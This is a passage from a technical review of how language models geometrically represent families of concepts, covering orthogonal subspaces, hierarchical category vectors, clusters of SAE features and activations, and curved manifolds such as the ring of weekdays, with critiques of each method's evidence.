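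Huang and Hahn first tested this in the kind of toy network that Elhage and colleagues used. They compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one active feature 75% of the time and none otherwise. In the trained network, each group occupied five dimensions and the two groups were perpendicular, although nothing in the set-up required them to be. They were less exactly perpendicular when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from the two groups were then rarely active together. With four groups and only ten dimensions, two of the groups overlapped.

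Their method for finding such subspaces, neighbour distance minimisation, needs only a large sample of activations h from one layer:

1. Multiply every activation by a square matrix R to get ĥ = Rh. R must be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it.
2. Cut the coordinates of ĥ into small equal blocks, for instance 1–32, 33–64 and so on. Each block is a subspace.
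3. Within each block, find the nearest neighbour of every activation, using only that block's coordinates.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, summed over the blocks.
5. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which is how much one reveals about the other. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions, and merge pairs that exceed a threshold. Stop when no pair does.

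Points tend to be closer to their nearest neighbours under the right cut because they spread over fewer dimensions. If a block holds a single group of mutually exclusive features, each activation falls on one of a few lines in that block, whereas activations spread over planes if the block mixes two groups. A thousand random points on a line of length 1 are on average about 0.0005 from their nearest neighbours. In a unit square, the average is about 0.016, some 30 times as large.

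The objective also has a link to mutual information. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a standard estimator computes it from the logarithms of nearest-neighbour distances. If H₁, …, H_S are the entropies of the blocks and H is the entropy of the whole activation, the total correlation is

C = H₁ + … + H_S − H.

C is zero when the blocks are independent, and for two blocks it equals their mutual information. Rotation leaves the joint entropy H unchanged, so a rotation that lowers the sum of the block entropies lowers C by the same amount. The method's link to C is only heuristic, since the method minimises distances and not their logarithms.

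In the toy network with two groups, the method began with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional blocks, each of which depended almost entirely on one group. With four groups and 400 features in 64 dimensions, it nearly recovered the true partition.

Because R is orthogonal, the blocks are perpendicular by construction. The method would return perpendicular blocks even from random noise or from a model whose true subspaces were 60° apart. It can therefore show that parts of an activation are nearly independent, but not that the model's subspaces are nearly orthogonal. Huang and Hahn list the assumption of strong orthogonality among the method's limitations. Low mutual information between blocks is also weak evidence by itself that the model uses them, because any Gaussian cloud of points splits into independent, perpendicular blocks along its principal components.

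The stronger evidence comes from intervening on the blocks. For certain tasks, earlier research had identified information that GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) uses, such as the identity of the previous token or the last two digits of a year. Huang and Hahn ran the model on two inputs that differed in one such item, copied one block at a time from one run into the other, and measured how much the output changed. They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 when one block has nearly all the effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory. Over five tests, their blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation, 0.38 for the better of two versions based on principal components, and 0.56 for blocks built from clusters of SAE features. They chose the best settings using the results of these same tests, so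 0.71 is probably somewhat too high.

The researchers also tested larger models on conflicts between memory and context. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks the model to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the prompt about 60% of the time. The researchers then ran the prompt with both mentions of the name replaced by an invented one, so the model had nothing to remember about the person. When they copied one 256-dimensional block from that run into the original run, the model followed the prompt every time. Copying the same block from a run that disrupted only the earlier statement did not change the rate of remembered answers. A separate 64-dimensional block affected only the use of the prompt. Some blocks in Gemma-2-2B were similarly specialised. These results show that the blocks influence the output separately,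 but not what each block computes, because nobody has mapped the full mechanism in either model.

In an early layer of GPT-2, the blocks held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic. These are variables, and weekdays and cities are both values of the same one, the current token. No token is both "Tuesday" and "Lyon", so by Huang and Hahn's reasoning the two families exclude each other and could share a subspace. Their results support separate subspaces for separate variables, which is a different claim from (c).

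### Parents and children

Categories can be nested, as when a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) examined what this implies for the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. Using whitened token vectors, they gave each category w a vector ℓ_w. In the ideal case, the dot product of ℓ_w with a word's vector is |ℓ_w|² if the word belongs to the category and zero otherwise. Raising the probability of animals would then leave the odds between "dog" and "cat" unchanged.

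A set of categories such as {mammal, bird, fish} becomes a polytope, a solid whose corners are the category vectors. Three categories give a triangle and four a tetrahedron. Under their assumptions, a theorem places four kinds of right angle:

- ℓ_animal is perpendicular to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal.
- ℓ_animal is perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.
- ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant is perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.
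- ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is perpendicular to ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal.

For example, the vectors could be animal = (2, 0, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0, 0), dog = (2, 1, 1, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 0, 1). Each child is its parent plus a refinement perpendicular to the parent. The categories themselves are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.89 between animal and mammal and 0.80 between mammal and bird. Claim (c) needs a comparison between contrasts in separate branches, such as bird minus mammal and tree minus flower, and none of the four statements provides one.

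Park and colleagues tested the theorem in Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a kind of" relations. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The other 30% scored near the predicted value, and random words scored near zero. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored near zero. So words in a category share a component, which can be estimated from some of them and is also present in the rest.

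They also added the direction from plants to animals to Gemma's final vector. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and lowered the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by 0.06. The standard deviation across the reptile-mammal pairs was 1.2, so individual pairs did shift, in both directions.

The evidence for right angles is harder to interpret. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was close to zero, as predicted. It was far from zero when a randomly chosen category replaced the parent, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. But random vectors would also give a cosine far from zero in this control. If r and c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71, because the difference includes −r.

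A simpler explanation is that the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose a parent category has N words whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. The parent's average has a squared length of 1/N. Its dot product with any one of those words is also 1/N, and so is its dot product with the average of any subset. The difference between the two averages is therefore perpendicular to the parent's average, whatever the words mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar point with six tokens in six dimensions and invented categories called "bleggs" and "rubes". (That example adds the vectors where it should average them, which spoils the first right angle but not the argument.)

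Park and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the trained ones, probably because words in a trained category share a large component, so two samples of them give nearly the same average. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors in the trained model and nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling.

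The polytopes are much weaker evidence. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of random points will almost always form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found polytopes for nonsense categories and for random token vectors. The hierarchical right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them. The evidence is therefore stronger for shared components within categories than for right angles between levels. It also covers only the model's output vectors and categories of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out these limits and proposes a method for the intermediate layers that can also handle names of several tokens, such as Babe Ruth.

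Word statistics may be enough to produce the pattern. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, study word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words near it. In an idealised version, the dot product of two word vectors equals a score M for how often the words occur together, relative to chance. They find that M falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree. If M depended only on that distance, the contrast bird − fish would be at right angles to animal − plant, with a dot product of zero, because "bird" and "fish" are each one step from "animal" and three from "plant".

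The same reasoning covers separate branches. The dot product of bird − fish with tree − flower is

M(bird, tree) − M(bird, flower) − M(fish, tree) + M(fish, flower).

All four pairs are four steps apart, so the terms cancel. In real text, "bird" presumably occurs near "tree" more often than the distance predicts, which would make the angle between the two contrasts less than 90 degrees. Contrasts between weekdays should be nearly orthogonal to contrasts between cities, as long as no weekday is especially associated with any city. Months and cities might be further from orthogonal, because "October" and "Munich" often appear together.

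The theory also predicts that the main directions of variation first separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and later separate finer ones. Nava and Wyart confirmed this in word2vec and found the same ordering in Gemma 2B's output vectors. They conclude that hierarchical geometry requires neither a special mechanism in the model nor exactly perpendicular concept directions.

### French chemists

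A tree gives each thing one parent, but a French chemist is both a French person and a chemist. Most of these studies remove such cases before measuring. Saglam and colleagues excluded abstracts that belonged to more than one field. Park and colleagues used one parent when WordNet listed several. Nava and Wyart pruned WordNet to a tree and kept only words with a single meaning among their candidates. The results therefore describe the concepts that best fit separate families.

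Park and colleagues' geometry allows a concept to have two parents. If ℓ_French and ℓ_chemist are perpendicular, the vector for French chemists can be their sum plus a remainder perpendicular to both, so it contains each parent's vector in full. French people differ from one another in profession, and so do German people. If a profession such as chemist adds the same vector for both nationalities, the two families vary in the same directions and every principal angle between their subspaces is 0°. They are parallel copies of one subspace, shifted by the difference between French and German. The perpendicular subspaces therefore belong to nationality and profession, which one person has at the same time, rather than to the French and German families.

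Sharing one profession subspace across nationalities also takes fewer dimensions. With ten nationalities and ten professions that each add a vector, all hundred combinations fit into 9 + 9 = 18 dimensions. If each nationality had its own profession subspace, perpendicular to all the others, the combinations would need 9 + 10 × 9 = 99 dimensions, and the model would have to learn "chemist" ten times. A real model may do something in between, since text about French chemists has associations, such as Lavoisier, that come from neither "French" nor "chemist" alone.

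Weekdays and cities have no members in common, but their activations still share properties. Each activation at "Tuesday" or "Lyon" reflects the token's position, the word before it and the topic of the text. Huang and Hahn found blocks for these properties in GPT-2. The raw activations of both families vary along these directions, so their subspaces overlap even if the model stores the day and the city in perpendicular subspaces. Averaging each weekday and each city over many contexts removes most of this shared variation. For seven weekdays and seven cities, it leaves two subspaces of at most six dimensions each, which would come within about 86° of each other by chance.

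## Clusters of feature directions and clusters of activations

A subspace extends without limit along each of its directions, so a family with its own subspace need not form a cluster. Some researchers have looked for clusters among the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and others among the activations themselves. As the first section explained, clusters in the dictionary don't establish that the activations form clusters.

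### Groups of feature directions

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure at three scales in SAE dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. At the smallest scale, they searched for parallelograms. If "woman" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "king", the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. If the two differences are parallel but unequal in length, the points form a trapezoid. For example, Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern would form a trapezoid if the same direction led from each country to its capital but the distances differed. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped similar differences with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, but among dictionary directions they found mostly noise.

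They then tried activations from an early layer, where many features correspond to single tokens, and found that word length obscured the parallelograms and trapezoids. Differences in length, such as that between "Switzerland" and "Bern", accounted for most of the largest component of the activation differences. The shapes became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that separate labelled groups and discards those along which members of the same group differ. But this method requires specifying in advance which pairs belong together, and like the flat boundaries in the last section, it can separate even randomly labelled groups if the space has enough dimensions. The improvement would be convincing if it also appeared for word pairs that were not used to choose the projection.

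At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that occur together also point in similar directions. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 directions for layer 12, of which 41 on average are active at any one token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. For every pair of features, they then computed the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

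φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(nᵢ(N − nᵢ)nⱼ(N − nⱼ)).

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, m₀₀ the number with neither, m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers with only one of them, nᵢ and nⱼ the numbers with each feature, and N the total number of blocks. Suppose a feature for equations and a feature for the word "theorem" are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are unrelated, they should share about 10 blocks, which makes φ about zero. If they share 50, φ is (50 × 850 − 50 × 50)/90,000 = 0.44. The researchers also tried a simpler measure, the share of blocks on which the two features agree. It would be high in both cases, 82% in the first and 90% in the second, because two rare features are usually both absent.

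A clustering algorithm then divided the features into groups, which the paper calls lobes, using only these coefficients, not the features' directions. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

To test whether the lobes match the geometry, the researchers grouped the same features a second time by the cosines between their directions, and measured the mutual information between the two groupings. Two random groupings share a little by chance, so the adjusted mutual information subtracts the expected amount, E, and rescales the rest:

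AMI = (MI − E) / (H − E),

where H is the average entropy of the two groupings. The result averages 0 for unrelated groupings and is 1 for identical ones. The real value was 954 standard deviations above the values they got after shuffling the labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features that it hadn't seen, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

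These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the groupings match, which the AMI itself does. For 16,000 features in two equal lobes, shuffled labels would give an AMI with a standard deviation of about 0.00006. A result 954 standard deviations above chance could then be an AMI of only 0.06, with the two groupings agreeing on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

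The SAE itself may produce some of the match. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and these would tend to have similar directions and appear in the same documents. But the match also fits Prieto and colleagues' finding that their small networks gave overlapping directions to words that often appeared together. Features with similar directions had higher phi coefficients in layer 12 than in layer 0, which suggests that the model's processing contributes to the match.

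At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the whole set of directions with a round Gaussian cloud, using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the set's principal axes. The set is clearly elongated, most of all in the middle layers. In layer 12, the nth largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to n^−0.47, so the hundredth was about 11% of the largest. In layers 0 and 24, the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25, and the hundredth was about a third of the largest. For 16,000 points from a round Gaussian cloud in 2,304 dimensions, even the smallest eigenvalue would be about a fifth of the largest.

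An elongated cloud need not contain clusters, so the researchers also estimated its entropy. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, and they call the cloud's shortfall from this maximum its clustering entropy. A shortfall is evidence that the cloud isn't Gaussian, but a curved sheet without gaps would have one too. The trend across layers is also unclear. According to the paper's text, the directions are most clustered in the middle layers, but according to a figure caption, the clustering entropy is lower there, which would mean less clustering by the paper's definition.

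Closeness may also be the wrong criterion for grouping related directions. Two features can be at right angles and still describe the same plane, like two points a quarter of a circle apart. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore groups dictionary directions by whether they fit into a common low-dimensional subspace. It uses 512 or 768 groups and keeps those that need at least three dimensions.

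### From directions to clumps

We can't infer where activations lie from the fact that some feature directions form a lobe. Li and colleagues counted two features as occurring together if both were active within the same 256 tokens, so features in the same lobe may never be active at the same token.

Activations can form clusters even when the feature directions do not. For example, three features with perpendicular directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ of length 1 produce activations of the form a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃. If each strength a is either 0 or 1 and every combination occurs, the activations form eight clusters, one at each of the 2³ corners of a cube.

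If the strengths vary, so that each feature is off half the time and otherwise has a strength between 0.8 and 1.2, seven of the corners spread out into short lines, small squares or a small cube. The gaps remain because no feature has a strength between 0 and 0.8. If a feature that is on can have any strength from 0 to 1, the gaps fill, and a path can lead from any activation to any other without crossing an empty stretch. An eighth of the activations are then at the corner where all three features are off, three-eighths are along the edges that meet at that corner, three-eighths are on the faces that meet there, and an eighth are inside the cube.

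Noise can also close the gaps. Even if the strengths are exactly 0 or 1, the eight density peaks merge into one when each coordinate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 or more. In a real model, dozens of other active features could act as noise for any three that a researcher picks.

Which features occur together also affects whether an activation is better described as a sum of features or as a member of a region. "Tuesday", "Friday" and "Sunday" exclude one another at a single token, so their activations would use only three of the cube's corners, or four if all three can be absent. Twenty independent on-off features have over a million combinations, so a list of 20 directions is far shorter than a list of all the regions. But if the 20 features exclude one another, 20 regions describe the activations just as briefly. Sums seem better suited to properties that combine freely,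 such as topic and tense, and regions to sets of alternatives, such as the days of the week.

### Clusters in contextual embeddings

Earlier research on clusters among activations began with the problem of anisotropy, the uneven spread of activations over directions. Ethayarajh (2019) found anisotropy in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported isolated clusters in the activations and argued that the spread is even within clusters. They also reported low-dimensional surfaces, which the next section covers.

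The argument depends on subtracting each cluster's average from its members, which removes the component they share and leaves the cosines between them close to zero on average. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) applied this to sentence embeddings of invoices, which represent each whole text as one vector, and found the clusters almost perfectly even.

However, an average near zero is a poor test of evenness. If n vectors add up to zero, as they must after centring, the average dot product between pairs is exactly −s/(n − 1), where s is their average squared length. For 1,000 vectors this is about −0.001s, however they are arranged. Cosines behave in much the same way. A cluster stretched along a single line, with half its points on each side of its centre, has cosines of 1 and −1 that average about zero, although it is as uneven as a cluster can be. An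 even cluster would also contradict claim (b), since it would vary equally in every direction.

*IsoScore* (2021) repeated the experiments of Cai and colleagues on GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT with a different measure of how evenly activations fill the available dimensions. By this measure, the models used even fewer dimensions than earlier work had suggested, and their activations did not necessarily occupy a narrow cone. The activations may still form separate clusters, but evenness within those clusters is not good evidence that they do.

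Clusters can also reflect something other than meaning. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* examined the vector DeBERTa computes at a marker before the text, which researchers often use as a summary of the text. When the invoices came with more text, the best number of clusters fell from 52 to 2 and nearly all the vectors had cosines above 0.99. The remaining clusters grouped the vectors by length, not by what the invoices were for.

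### A map made of local clouds

The mixture of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B is a much more detailed attempt to map regions. It describes the density of activations at a point x as a weighted sum of K Gaussian clouds:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, C_K), with C_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ.

The weight π_k is the share of activations in cloud k, μ_k is the cloud's centre, and C_k is its covariance. The ten columns of W_k give the main directions in which the cloud varies. Ψ adds independent noise to each coordinate, with the same variances for every cloud. Each cloud is therefore roughly a ten-dimensional sheet with some thickness. A full covariance matrix in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have about 8.4 million distinct entries per cloud, but W_k has only 40,960.

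The researchers fitted 12 of these mixtures: one with 1,000 clouds, one with 8,000 and one with 32,000 for each of two layers in each model. They ran k-means on 4 million activations to find the starting centres. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions, weights and noise so that each mixture assigned higher density to 100 million activations from real text. The mixtures with 32,000 clouds have an average of about 3,100 activations per cloud.

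The method decomposes an activation by finding the cloud most likely to have produced it and estimating the activation's offset from that cloud's centre. For example, suppose a cloud in two dimensions has its centre at (10, 0), a single direction of variation W = (0, 3), and noise with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. An activation at (10.5, 2) is 2 above the centre. In the vertical direction, the cloud has a variance of 9 from W and 1 from noise, so the method attributes nine-tenths of the vertical displacement to W. The activation splits into the centre (10, 0), an offset of (0, 1.8) and an unexplained remainder of (0.5, 0.2).

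Some of the resulting regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in varying contexts, and others were broad, such as one covering film genres. Gemma's regions were more often narrow, especially in the larger mixtures, while most of Llama's were still broad even with 32,000 clouds. Broad regions are better evidence for claim (a), because a narrow one may show only that activations at the same token lie together. If "Tuesday" and "Friday" each have a narrow region in Gemma, the weekdays form a family only if those regions are close together.

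One region in Llama covered US cities. Moving an activation towards the region's centre raised the model's probability for names such as Newark, Omaha and Honolulu. One of the region's local directions promoted East Coast places such as Hartford and Stamford, and another promoted words about suburbs. This is close to what claims (a) and (b) describe, though we can't tell from one example how typical it is.

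A broader test covered 670 clouds from the mixtures of 8,000. GPT-5-mini, a language model, judged how many of the three clouds with the nearest centres shared each cloud's theme. At least one did for 61% of the clouds, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. On average, 1.17 of the three neighbours shared the theme, or 39%. If each neighbour had a 39% chance independently of the others, 77% of the clouds would have at least one match and only 6% would have three, so the matches are concentrated in some parts of the space.

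Shafran and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen clouds share a theme. Random pairs would have to share a theme 27% of the time for 61% of the clouds to have at least one match by chance, which seems unlikely for thousands of clouds covering general text. So the result probably reflects organisation by theme, but without that baseline, it's hard to say how strong the organisation is.

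### What the regions don't establish

A mixture model returns as many regions as the researcher specifies, whether or not there are gaps between them. If points are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and k-means is set to find ten clusters, it places centres at about 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. These clusters touch, and their boundaries fall where they do only because the researcher chose ten. The interpretable regions in Llama and Gemma could likewise be neighbouring patches of one continuous cloud. The list of centres doesn't show what lies between them, though a researcher could inspect the mixture's density there.

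The centres also depend on where the fit starts. The average distance between them was 108 when the fit started from k-means, 144 from randomly chosen activations, and 72 from random vectors. This is weak evidence against sharply separated clusters, because a fit can get stuck in a poor solution even when the clusters are real, and both random starts fitted the data less well than k-means.

Every activation is assigned to a region, even if none fits it well. Shafran and colleagues warn that an activation unlike those in the training text may be assigned to the nearest region and have a high reconstruction error. An activation in a gap between regions would still get a label, and only a high reconstruction error or low density would show that it lies in a gap.

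The fits also give little support to claim (b), that a family varies in a few dimensions. Replacing each activation with its k-means centre gives a squared error only 1.3 to 1.5 times that of a mixture with the same number of clouds. The ten local directions may well be the most meaningful ones, but they therefore account for only roughly a quarter to a third of the variation around the centres.

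### A sum of features or one region

An SAE rebuilds an activation from dozens of directions that are available everywhere in the space, while the mixture uses one centre and a local offset. In the comparison by Shafran and colleagues, about 75% of an SAE's active features had no clear connection to the text. The mixture's much higher interpretability score, reported in the first section, needs some caution because the score weights each part by its length, and a centre's length includes whatever component all activations share. That component therefore raises the score when a centre has a sensible label, even though it is unrelated to the centre's theme.

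Neither method is consistently more accurate. With 32,000 clouds, the mixture had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE at one of the two layers in each model, and a higher error at the other. (The paper's text says the SAEs did better throughout, but its table shows otherwise.)

Intervention experiments can test whether the model's behaviour depends on regions. The researchers used a benchmark in which a method has to find the part of an activation that holds a given piece of information, then change that part so that the model's answer changes to match. They fitted smaller mixtures, with 25 to 250 clouds, to the benchmark's examples. Region centres alone were enough for facts about an entity (with scores of 86% for its continent, 64% for its language and 59% for its country), but not for tracking an answer's position in a multiple-choice question.

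It is tempting to conclude that the model stores countries as regions. But the researchers also tried a single factor model, which has one centre and one set of directions for the whole space, and it matched the mixture on the entity facts. The centres contain this information, but a description without regions captures it equally well. The single model did much worse on answer position:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
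|---|---|---|
| Single factor model | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| SAE | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Principal components | 77.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Distributed alignment search | 92.0% | 91.7% |

Shafran and colleagues take the gap between the single factor model and the mixture as support for local structure. But principal components don't use regions either, and they came within about two points of the mixture on Gemma and did better than it on Llama. The single factor model may have done poorly because it had only 25 or 50 directions, rather than because it lacked regions. Distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples, did best of all, and its directions also apply across the whole space.

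Steering gives better evidence that location matters. In Gemma's layer 18, moving activations towards a region's centre scored 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance and fluency. Adding a multiple of the centre to the activation scored only 0.12. For SAE directions, adding worked slightly better than moving towards them, at 0.195 compared with 0.177. Centres therefore seem to work as positions in activation space, while SAE directions seem to work as offsets to add. All these scores are low, and steering towards centres generally produced somewhat less fluent text than steering with SAE directions. Larger mixtures weren't consistently better at steering.

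An independent test supports this. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods, including the mixture, on four models and six families: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method represented a family as a shape in activation space, such as a line, a subspace or a cloud. The researchers drew random points from the shape, moved activations part of the way towards them, and checked whether the model then wrote about the family and covered its full range. Affine subspaces, which have a centre away from the origin, did better than single directions and subspaces through the origin. Much of the advantage came from the centre rather than the choice of directions. No method consistently did better than prompting the model.

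This supports claim (a), because it suggests that a family has a characteristic location. But the design puts shapes without a centre at a disadvantage. Their random points fall around the origin, so the intervention removes part of the component that all activations share. A family's average contains both that component and whatever is specific to the family. Centring these shapes on the average activation across all text would show how much of the benefit comes from the family's own location.

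### Why next-token training might create clusters

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) offers a reason to expect related words to cluster. It starts from a table S with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives a centred table, S̃. The singular value decomposition S̃ = UΣVᵀ writes this table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. In an idealised model that can choose its word and context vectors freely, the directions of these vectors after long training come approximately from this decomposition. The word vectors approach the rows of UΣ^½, up to a rotation and an overall scale.

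Take four words and four contexts:

| | The meeting is on | She left last | He lives in | The capital is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lisbon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every column averages ½, so centring turns the ones into ½ and the zeros into −½. This leaves a single pattern, which separates days from cities. "Tuesday" and "Friday" get identical vectors because they follow the same contexts, and "Lisbon" and "Oslo" match each other for the same reason. Context vectors likewise cluster by which words can come next.

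The two families in this example point in opposite directions, unlike in the common picture. With F families of equal size, each with its own contexts, the cosine between any two family centres is −1/(F − 1). For 1,000 families this is about −0.001, so the theory predicts nearly perpendicular centres when there are many families. Claim (c) is a separate claim about the directions in which members of a family differ.

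Suppose we add a fifth context, "The day before Wednesday is", which only "Tuesday" can follow. The table then has two patterns, with sizes (singular values) of 2.07 and 0.68. The larger one still mostly separates days from cities, and the smaller one mostly separates "Tuesday" from "Friday". Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, with a simplified training loss and small starting weights, the time the model takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's size. It would therefore take about three times as long to separate the two days as to separate days from cities. They observed a similar order in a small two-layer transformer, which could distinguish animals from plants after 20 passes through the data. Finer distinctions, such as which animals live in water, appeared between passes 40 and 200.

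In data from real text, most individual patterns had no obvious meaning, but combinations of them did. The researchers grouped words by whether they scored positive or negative on each of the first five to seven patterns. In simplified versions of two text collections, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, this produced groups of past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Like a mixture model, this method divides any cloud of points into groups, so the results show that the patterns carry meaning but not that there are gaps between the groups.

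The researchers also found meaningful groups in GPT-2's word vectors by decomposing the vectors directly, because the table of contexts would have been impractical to build. The result confirms that the vectors are organised by meaning, but it doesn't show whether that organisation comes from the table.

The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as words, but Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions for about 128,000 tokens. The theory also covers only the vectors that the model uses to choose the next word at the end of its computation, so it can't directly explain why regions in Gemma's layers 6 and 18 so often correspond to the current token. How distinct the clusters are also depends on the text. Contexts that allow exactly the same next words would coincide, but real contexts overlap in their possible next words to every degree, and the theory gives no reason to expect a gap between two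 contexts that share most of them.

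## Curved and continuous families of concepts

Some families of concepts, such as the hours of the day, the colours of the spectrum and the length of a line of text, change in small steps with no obvious dividing lines. If activations change in the same way, they form a curve or a sheet with no gaps between neighbouring values. Such a family can satisfy claims (a), closeness, and (b), few dimensions, without containing any clusters.

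### Manifolds and their dimension

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, such as a curve, the surface of a ball or a bent sheet of paper. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, which is one for a curve and two for a sheet. This can be much smaller than the number of principal components needed to describe it, because a curve can bend through many dimensions. For example, the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku has an intrinsic dimension of one but needs about six principal components.

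*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines a concept as a set of possible values with a notion of which values are near each other. A representation manifold is the set of points produced by a continuous map that gives each value its own point in activation space. An interval of years becomes a curve, and a circle of hues becomes a loop. On this definition, a concept with only seven values gives seven points, and a ring drawn through them adds positions that correspond to no value.

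One common way to estimate intrinsic dimension compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. In k dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the kth power of its radius. If the points are locally spread evenly, the chance that r₁ is less than half of r₂ is therefore 1/2ᵏ, which is one half on a curve, a quarter on a sheet and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) works out as 1/k, so the estimate is

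k ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁)).

If the average is 0.05, the second neighbour is typically only a few per cent farther away than the first, and k = 20.

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) studied six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper reports intrinsic dimensions of only 1–3% of the number of dimensions in the activation vector, or about 8 to 23 in a model with 768. Saglam and colleagues often needed several times that share to capture 90% of the variance within one scientific field. The two results are compatible because a curved surface spreads its variance over more directions than the number of coordinates needed to describe it.

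These estimates depend heavily on the data. Activations at the weekday in "It was 3 pm on Tuesday" have at most two dimensions if only the hour and the day change, while general web text varies in many more ways. The estimates also depend on the distance between neighbouring points. A curve blurred by noise in 50 directions looks about 50-dimensional if neighbours are closer together than the width of the blur, and one-dimensional if they are farther apart. Collecting more text reduces this distance slowly, since halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points.

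A low dimension estimate also doesn't show whether the data has gaps. The estimator only compares close neighbours, so it gives 15 whether the data forms seven separate 15-dimensional balls or one large one.

### Seven days in a ring

The best-studied curved family is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one direction. They grouped SAE dictionary entries with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of each resulting cloud of points. In one group, the seven days lay in calendar order around a circle. Months also formed a circle, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

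A two-dimensional cloud of points doesn't always require a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle meets neither condition. A point's horizontal position on the circle limits its vertical position to two values, so the coordinates are dependent under any rotation. The weekday group in GPT-2 ranked ninth of 1,000 on a score that combines tests for both conditions.

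The ring adds an order to the clusters described in the last section. Seven unrelated categories could all be equally far apart, which would take six dimensions. But when the days are evenly spaced on a ring with a radius of 1, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday, 1.56 from Wednesday and 1.95 from Thursday.

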